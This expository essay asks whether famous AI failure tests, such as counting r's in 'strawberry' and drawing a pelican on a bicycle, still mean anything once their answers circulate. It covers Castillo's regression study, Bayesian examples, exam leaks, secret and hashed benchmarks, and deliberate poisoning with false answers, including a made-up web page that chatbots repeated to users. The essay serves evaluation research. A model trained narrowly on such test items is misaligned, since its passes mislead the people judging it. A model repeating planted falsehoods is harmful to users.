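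In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (July 2026), Dylan Castillo carried out a systematic version of Willison's check. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, then ran each prompt three times on seven models, producing 1,008 drawings. The models, each from a different company, were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the overall action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

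Across all seven models, the pelican ranked sixth of the eight animals and the bicycle ranked fifth of the six vehicles. The famous combination of the two ranked 42nd of 48. But pelicans may be harder to draw than cats, and bicycles are certainly harder than skateboards, so a low rank doesn't rule out special training.

To allow for difficulty, Castillo fitted a regression, a formula that splits each score into parts:

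score = company's general level + difficulty of the combination + company's boost for pelicans + company's boost for bicycles + company's extra boost for the two together

Seven companies and three boosts gave 21 estimates. The pelican estimates ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. The bicycle estimates ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Gemini figure would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but about one of 21 estimates should fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, and this was the only one that did. The largest extra boost for a pelican on a bicycle was +0.35, for GLM-5.2, which could also easily be chance.

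Castillo also looked for signs of a memorized picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination had every drawing facing the same way. But 81% of all drawings with bicycles and 78% of those with pelicans faced right, and in three other combinations all but one or two drawings faced the same way. The same background details did not keep appearing with the pelican on a bicycle, whereas every flamingo on a boat had a sun.

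Castillo concludes that there is little evidence of targeted training, at least of an obvious kind. In a post with the same title, Willison (2026) praised the study as far more diligent than his own occasional checks. The margins of error on the boosts averaged about ±0.6 points on a five-point scale, so the experiment could have missed a smaller but still fairly large improvement. Halving those margins would take about four times as many drawings, raising the cost from roughly $80 to $320.

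The regression also can't detect whether all seven companies trained equally on pelicans riding bicycles, a limitation Castillo doesn't list. Because it measures each company's boost relative to the average of the seven, such training would make the combination look easier than it is, and no company would stand out. The combination's rank of 42nd makes this less likely, but nobody knows where it would have ranked without training. Running the same 48 prompts on models from before October 2024 would give a rough idea.

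Castillo acknowledges the most important objection, that a company could train on the whole family of drawings. Its model's scores would then rise for all 48 combinations, and it would look like a model that was just good at drawing. Castillo says that Google openly works on SVG drawing in general and that other companies may do so more quietly. A Hacker News commenter, OtherShrezzing, suspects that data vendors sell private collections of well-drawn animals on vehicles, but offers no evidence.

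When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's questions, its accuracy on some benchmarks rose by about 20% on both the questions it had seen and the ones it hadn't. It usually didn't improve on related benchmarks. A company that trained a model on drawings of flamingos on scooters and cats in boats might therefore improve its drawings of pelicans on bicycles, and of every animal in Castillo's test.

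A tester can partly address this by comparing tasks that vary in how closely they resemble the famous one. A heron on a bicycle is very close, a whale on a boat is less so, and a diagram of a bridge has neither an animal nor a vehicle. If a model drew animals on vehicles much better than anything else, its developer would probably have trained it on such drawings. The model would still have learned a real but narrow skill, which is quite different from memorizing one picture.

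Castillo's result also doesn't apply to questions with short answers. A good drawing takes many lines of code, and most of the pelicans Willison has published are poor examples to learn from. The strawberry question has a one-word answer that thousands of people have posted correctly. When a programmer made a similar comparison with "blueberry", GPT-5 Chat did far worse on the less famous word.

### The methods compared

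Completion, recognition and comparison with similar tasks can all work on a single short question, even when the model's training data is secret. Only comparison with similar tasks also tests whether the model has the skill.

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the data | The training data | The question was in the data | The data has no copy in the wordings searched |
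| Completing the question | The model, with web search off | The model has learned the wording | Very little |
| Canary string | The model, with web search off | The data included a document with the string | Very little, and nothing about a viral question |
| Min-K% Prob and similar tests | Token probabilities and similar unseen questions | The model finds the text unusually predictable | Very little, especially after reinforcement learning |
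| Order test | Token probabilities and a whole dataset in a fixed order | The model has very likely seen the dataset | Nothing about a single question |
| Recognition | The model, with web search off | The model has learned about the question | Almost nothing |
| Comparison with similar tasks | The model and many repeated runs | The model does unusually well on the famous task | Any special boost is too small to detect, or extends to the similar tasks |

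## What a pass is worth before and after publicity

Premise 4 is that a pass on a viral failure is weak evidence that the model has the skill. The more often a model without the skill would pass anyway, the weaker the evidence. Nobody has measured that rate for a real model, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

### A worked example

Suppose a model that can count letters answers the strawberry question correctly 95% of the time, and a model that can't does so 5% of the time. Before testing a new model, someone thinks there is a 30% chance that it can count letters. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance after a pass:

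P(skill | pass) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.320 ≈ 89%

In a group of 1,000 such models, 285 of the 300 that can count would pass, as would 35 of the 700 that can't. So 285 of the 320 passes would come from models that can count.

Now suppose the question has become famous, and exposure supplies the right answer in 80% of cases, whether or not the model can count. In the other 20%, the model does as well as it would have done before. The pass rates become:

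with the skill: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.99

without the skill: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.81

This time 297 of the models that can count pass, and so do 567 of those that can't. The chance that a passing model can count is 297 / 864, or about 34%, which is hardly more than the 30% before the test.

| Cases in which exposure supplies the answer | Pass rate with the skill | Pass rate without it | Chance of the skill after a pass | Chance of the skill after a fail |
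| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |
| 20% | 96% | 24% | 63% | 2% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 52.5% | 44% | 2% |
| 80% | 99% | 81% | 34% | 2% |

Even a little exposure makes a pass much weaker evidence of ability. If exposure supplies the answer in one case in five, a pass raises the chance that the model has the ability to 63%, compared with 89% without exposure.

The last column doesn't change. Before the publicity, a model without the skill fails 95% of the time and a model with it 5% of the time, so a fail is 19 times as likely from a model that can't count. Afterward the failure rates are 19% and 1%, and the ratio is still 19 to 1. If *e* is the share of cases in which exposure supplies the answer, it cancels out:

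[(1 − *e*) × 0.95] / [(1 − *e*) × 0.05] = 19

Fails become rarer, falling from 680 of the 1,000 models to 136, but each one is as informative as before.

Ten passes in a row on "strawberry" make luck unlikely, but a model that has memorized "three" will also pass ten times. A less famous word is a much better test. If nobody has publicized the answer for "cranberry", a pass on it after the pass on "strawberry" raises the chance that the model can count letters from 34% to 91%. A pass on "cranberry" alone would have raised it from 30% to 89%, so the pass on "strawberry" adds only about two points.

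### If exposure and skill are related

The calculation assumes that exposure is equally likely to supply the answer to models with and without the skill. The likelihood may in fact be higher for either group.

Newer and larger models are more likely to be able to count, and probably also more likely to have learned the famous answer. Newer models' training data can include more posts about it, and larger models need fewer copies of a text to memorize it. Suppose exposure supplies the answer to 90% of the models with the skill and 50% of those without it. A pass then raises the chance that a model has the skill from 30% to 45%. A fail becomes even stronger evidence that a model lacks the skill, at 95 to 1, because models with the skill now fail only 0.5% of the time.

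On the other hand, a developer might add the answer in post-training because people are making fun of its model for being unable to count. If the chance that a model was trained on the answer is 50% with the skill and 90% without it, a pass raises the chance that the model has the skill only from 30% to 32%. A fail also loses most of its weight as evidence, dropping to about 4 to 1 against the skill.

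Exposure can also make a model fail. Libert and Henselmans (2026) report in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* that when well-known prompts for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests enter training data, they can make a model fail more often on those exact prompts. Posts that repeat the wrong answer for "strawberry" could have a similar effect. If publicity led 20% of models to answer "two" regardless of whether they could count, and had no other effect, the failure rates would be 24% for models that can count and 96% for models that can't. A failure would then be 4 times as likely from a model that can't count as from one that can, instead of 19 times.

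So a fail usually keeps more of its weight as evidence after publicity than a pass does, but that weight stays exactly the same only under the simple assumptions of the first calculation.

### Screenshots of failures are a biased sample

A failure counts fully as evidence only if the tester decided to include that run before seeing the answer. A shared screenshot is good evidence that a model can fail, but not that it usually does, because people share it when the answer is wrong. If 10,000 people ask a question that a model gets right 99% of the time, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer they can post. Their screenshots would look just as convincing as those from a model that is wrong half the time.

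This selection can also make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't changed. If a model fails a question 30% of the time, someone who sees a screenshot of the failure and tries the question will get the right answer 70% of the time. The same model would answer correctly ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so repeated runs like Opper's on the car wash question are a much better check.

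The way questions are selected can affect the results of a whole test, as a 2022 argument shows. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, had published a list of questions that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, got wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version, which got four clearly right. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus quotes Davis's objection that Alexander "only tested examples that the old version got wrong", and so could not detect answers that had got worse.

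A model that failed each of these prompts 30% of the time would pass about four out of six without any improvement. Nobody knows GPT-3's failure rates, so the newer version may well have been better. Davis ran the full set of questions from his article with Marcus and found a much smaller improvement: the newer version corrected some old mistakes and made some new ones. He could do this because he and Marcus had published all of their roughly 150 GPT-3 examples, not just the embarrassing ones.

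Companies can selectively publicize successes rather than failures. In April 2026, ChatGPT's account announced that the chatbot could now pass the strawberry test, a question chosen because of an earlier failure.

### Leaked questions in exams for people

Companies that run exams have had to deal with leaked questions for decades. They call it item preknowledge when a test taker has seen a question before the exam. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, model its effect with the same formula as the strawberry example:

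new pass rate = (1 − π) × old pass rate + π

Here π is the share of test takers who have seen the question. The formula assumes that having seen it is unrelated to ability and that everyone who has seen it answers correctly. If 60% of people normally get a question right and 10% have now seen it, the pass rate rises to 64%.

Chen and colleagues advise against relying only on a rise in the pass rate, because a later group of test takers may be better. They use questions that have never appeared before to estimate the group's ability, then predict how many people should get each old question right. If many more do, the question may have leaked. In one simulation, each 50-question exam included at least five new questions. Comparing "strawberry" with unpublicized words follows the same logic, because the other words show how well the model can count letters.

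The method sometimes flags questions that have not leaked. When the simulation did not provide the exact leak rates, the typical share of these false alarms among flagged questions rose to as much as about 70%. Chen and colleagues still think this is manageable, because the exam's staff would have only a few flagged questions to review each time.

Seeing questions in advance may help real test takers less than the formula assumes. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (Chen, Lu and Moustaki, 2019) analyzed a professional licensing exam with 170 questions and 1,624 test takers. The exam's organizers had identified 41 people as likely cheaters and believed that 64 questions had leaked. The paper estimated that a cheater's odds of answering a leaked question correctly were about 2.4 times those of an equally able person who hadn't cheated.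 That would raise a 50% chance to 71% rather than 100%.

If exposure helped language models only that much, premise 4 would be much weaker. In the strawberry example, the pass rate without the skill would rise from 5% to about 11%, and a pass would still raise the chance of the skill to 79%. But one short answer repeated across the internet is probably easier to recall than the answers to 64 exam questions. GPT-5 Chat's results on "strawberry" and "blueberry" look more like the 80% case.

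### Kaplan and the computerized GRE

Exam companies try to prevent leaks by limiting how often each question appears, which is called exposure control. *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing* explains that with a paper exam, the company can set rules in advance for reusing questions and for how often people can retake the exam. This is harder with a computerized adaptive test, which people take on different days and which chooses each question based on their earlier answers. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* says that choosing questions this way can make some appear too often and others hardly ever.

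In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan showed how serious the problem was for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools require. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported that 20 Kaplan employees each took the computerized version once and tried to remember as many questions as they could. Together they collected 70–80% of the questions on the test. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, suspended the computerized version for a week and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students.

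ETS also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group critical of standardized exams, describes documents from the case. ETS had used a single pool of questions from November 1993 to September 1994, although two of its test developers had warned that people could memorize parts of the pool and combine them. Another employee had written that "no amount of exposure control" could prevent this.

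ETS and Kaplan settled in January 1998. Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again, according to *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998), which puts the number of test takers at 22. The judge said Kaplan had proved that some questions came up often enough to make cheating possible.

ETS's solution was to give future versions more question pools, hundreds of additional questions and more scrambling, a spokesman told The Daily Pennsylvanian (*ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999*, 1995). GRE questions still appeared later on websites in Asia, according to The Harvard Crimson, and ETS spent four years and $12 million on a revised test that it then abandoned, blaming a shortage of places to take it.

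The GRE leak resembles a viral failure in that both turn a test question into something people can remember. But there are important differences:

- Exam companies usually have honest test takers to compare with the cheaters. All copies of a language model have the same training, so if one has memorized the answer, the others have too.
- The GRE has many questions, so a single leaked one has little effect on the total score, whereas people often treat "strawberry" as the whole exam.
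- ETS can stop using a leaked question, but nobody can make the public stop asking how many r's are in "strawberry".
- A person who studies leaked questions knows that this is cheating. A developer may train on a viral question without noticing.

Truong, Wang and colleagues add in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a commercial model usually means sending its developer the full text of every question. The developer can store the questions and later train on them. By contrast, they say, people who take an exam remember little of it and are unlikely to share what they remember. The Kaplan episode suggests that they underestimate how much people remember and share, but they are right that a company's computers can keep a perfect copy after one test.

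### Old failures, narrow fixes and other evidence

The original failure is still meaningful. If someone claimed in 2024 that a chatbot could reliably count letters, the strawberry question was a good counterexample, and a later model's pass doesn't change that. Marcus similarly argues that newer models' success on some of the examples he and Davis used doesn't undermine their 2020 conclusion that GPT-3 had "a poor grasp of reality".

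Marcus also said that GPT-3's successors had the same underlying problem. GPT-3's failures can't establish that, because the successors are different models. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. But two people who can try as many questions as they like will find failures in almost any imperfect model, even one that is right 95% of the time. To show that the problem remains, they would have to report how often the model fails on questions chosen in advance.

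Even a very narrow fix can be worth making. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, OpenAI quickly patched one of its chatbots after users published biased and prejudiced answers from it. The patch made the chatbot refuse requests that led to such answers, using a largely standard message, and it worked to some extent. This benefited people who would otherwise have seen those answers, whether or not the model had learned anything general about prejudice.

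The strawberry fix helps almost nobody, but some narrow fixes would please the person who set the test. Willison jokes that his long-term plan is to trick AI companies into spending vast resources on cheating at his pelican test, because all he wants is a great picture of a pelican riding a bicycle.

The strongest evidence that a new model can count letters may come from tasks other than the "strawberry" question. Suppose its results on many unfamiliar tasks already make it 95% likely that it can count. If a model that can't count would still pass the "strawberry" question 80% of the time because it saw the answer in training, a pass raises that likelihood to only about 96%. Someone who concludes that the model can count is probably right, but almost entirely because of the other results.

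Under the same assumptions, a fail would still lower the chance from 95% to 50%. This is a good reason to keep asking famous questions even after they have become nearly useless for confirming a skill.

Other results should raise the starting estimate more when the tasks are more similar. For example, Google DeepMind's test of new questions based on viral failures had no letter-counting category, so the best models' high scores on it should raise the estimate for letter counting only somewhat.

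### Keeping the questions secret

The simplest way to keep a question useful as a test is not to publish it. In April 2025, someone posted a thread on Hacker News titled *Share your AI prompt that stumps every model*. The first user to reply wrote "No, please don't" and recommended keeping a few personal prompts in reserve for judging new models, because well-known tests were too likely to leak into training data.

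Another user answered that it was trivial to make up more. A third said it was no longer so easy, because their old prompts had stopped working and they hadn't found a replacement. As models improve, questions that still expose a weakness become harder to find, so a published one is harder to replace.

*Question the Premise* (Sutton, 2025) describes one such test, which the journalist Kelsey Piper kept secret until OpenAI's o4-mini-high passed it. She would show a model a complicated chess position and ask for "mate in one", a single move that wins the game. The correct answer was that no such move existed. Publicity could not have caused the pass, but revealing the test made it less useful for every later model. A model could also learn to answer "there is no mate" to any such question, so a good replacement would include positions in which there is one, as paired tests like CORE-100 do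 for errands.

Larger tests use secrecy too. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a collection of very difficult math problems, is entirely private, and developers have to submit their models to a controlled testing service. Because the public can't check the problems, two experts solved each one without first seeing the author's solution.

The main drawback of keeping a test secret is that outsiders can't check it. They can't tell whether a question was ambiguous, whether the official answer was wrong or whether the tester asked ten questions and reported the one the model got wrong. When someone on social media says that a model failed a secret question, readers must rely mostly on that person's reputation. A viral failure is persuasive because anyone can read the question and see the mistake.

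Private testers may also have conflicts of interest. Truong and colleagues discuss Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and sells training data to AI developers. If that data resembles its tests, its customers' models could have an advantage that outsiders can't see. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private but publishing how the test works, what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. That would help outsiders judge the design, though they still couldn't check individual questions.

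Some tests publish the questions and hide only the answers. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* warns that this makes errors harder to analyze and forces researchers to depend on whoever holds the answers. Hiding the answer to a viral failure would also be pointless, because any reader can count the r's in "strawberry" and post the result.

### Fixing the questions in advance

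A tester can keep a question secret and still prove later that it hasn't changed by using a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and it is practically impossible to find another text that produces it. The tester publishes the code before running the test and publishes the questions and answers afterward. Anyone can then run the hash function on them and check that the codes match.

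*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a testing system built on this idea. Testers commit to their questions before a round begins, keep them private until it ends and never use them again. Publicly generated random numbers determine which questions the testers must reveal for inspection, so they can't prepare those in advance. Testers whose scores look suspicious compared with everyone else's can lose money and reputation.

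*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a related method, hashmarks, which publishes a test's questions with hashed versions of the correct answers, so that people can evaluate models openly without seeing the answers. This wouldn't work for letter counting, because someone could hash "one", "two" and "three" and see which result matched. A tester who hashes a question and its answer together can prevent such guessing by adding a long random string and revealing it at the end.

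A hash proves only that the text hasn't changed. A critic could publish hashes for 100 questions and later reveal only the five that a model failed. To prevent this, the critic should publish a single hash of a document containing all 100 questions, state how many times each will be run, and release everything afterward. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) recommends similar rules for a competition. Developers would submit a fixed version of their model before the questions are opened, every model would run under the same conditions, and the organizers would have to release the questions at the end.

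This makes the result possible to check, but only after the test, and the questions can't be used again. In February 2026, the mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues tried something similar in *First Proof* (2026). They published ten questions from their own research that they had never shared publicly, and encrypted the answers. People had a week to try the questions with AI before the mathematicians released their solutions. This first round had no rules or grading, so the organizers used the experience to design a more formal test of four AI systems, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). Each round needs new questions from experts, which is much more work than most people would do to test letter counting.

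### Making new questions

For letter counting, making new questions is easier than keeping old ones secret. A program can pick any word and letter, count how often the letter appears, and produce thousands of questions with answers in a second. Unlike a secret question, the program can be public, so outsiders can check the method and generate their own examples.

The research group Epoch AI used a program to generate the 100 positions in its *Chess Puzzles* test. The positions appear nowhere else, and the chess engine Stockfish confirmed that each has a single best move. For some tests, using recent questions also reduces the chance that a model saw them in training. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 solved all ten old problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

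New questions may differ in difficulty, however, and the recent Codeforces problems could have been harder. In 2024, researchers wrote a new version of GSM8K, a well-known set of school math problems, that matched the original in the kind of task, complexity and how often people solved the problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* reports that some models scored much lower on the new set. For letter counting, a tester can match words by length and number of repeated letters. Matching questions like the car wash one takes much more work, because people have to check that each new scenario has a clear answer.

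A developer can also train on the generator itself. The model will then probably learn to count letters, but a pass will be much weaker evidence of a broader skill, such as paying attention to detail. Epoch AI therefore won't name the game used in a second test, *Mystery Game Puzzles*, so that developers can't easily prepare for it. This secrecy again means that outsiders can't judge whether the game is a good test of reasoning.

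### Planting false answers

Steve Cosman is trying to protect a public test by spoiling the training data with mislabeled pelicans. The project has grown into a website for the Pelicans Riding Bicycles Enthusiasts Club, which presents seven drawings as museum "specimens" with solemn descriptions. The club praises one drawing's "confident treatment of the beak" but adds that "wheel-count remains nominal". On its *Contributing* page, the club asks for more pelicans and for "additional breathless superlatives" about the ones it has.

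Willison (2026), in *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles*, writes that he firmly approves of the project, and that most of the pelicans he has published himself "count as poisoning too". The project is mainly a joke, and nothing suggests that it has affected a model. Seven drawings are a tiny amount of training data, and Castillo found little sign that companies were training for the pelican test. For the strawberry question, thousands of correct answers would outnumber a few false ones.

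If planting false answers did work, it would restore some of the value of a pass, but it would also make a fail weaker evidence that a model lacked the skill. A model that could count might still answer "two" because it had learned the planted answer.

False answers can also mislead people unconnected to the test. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their ability to eat hot dogs. The journalist invented all of it, including a championship in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claims to users. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots probably found the page through web search, not training. A planted answer could therefore mislead users within a day, though its effect on a future model's training would be uncertain.
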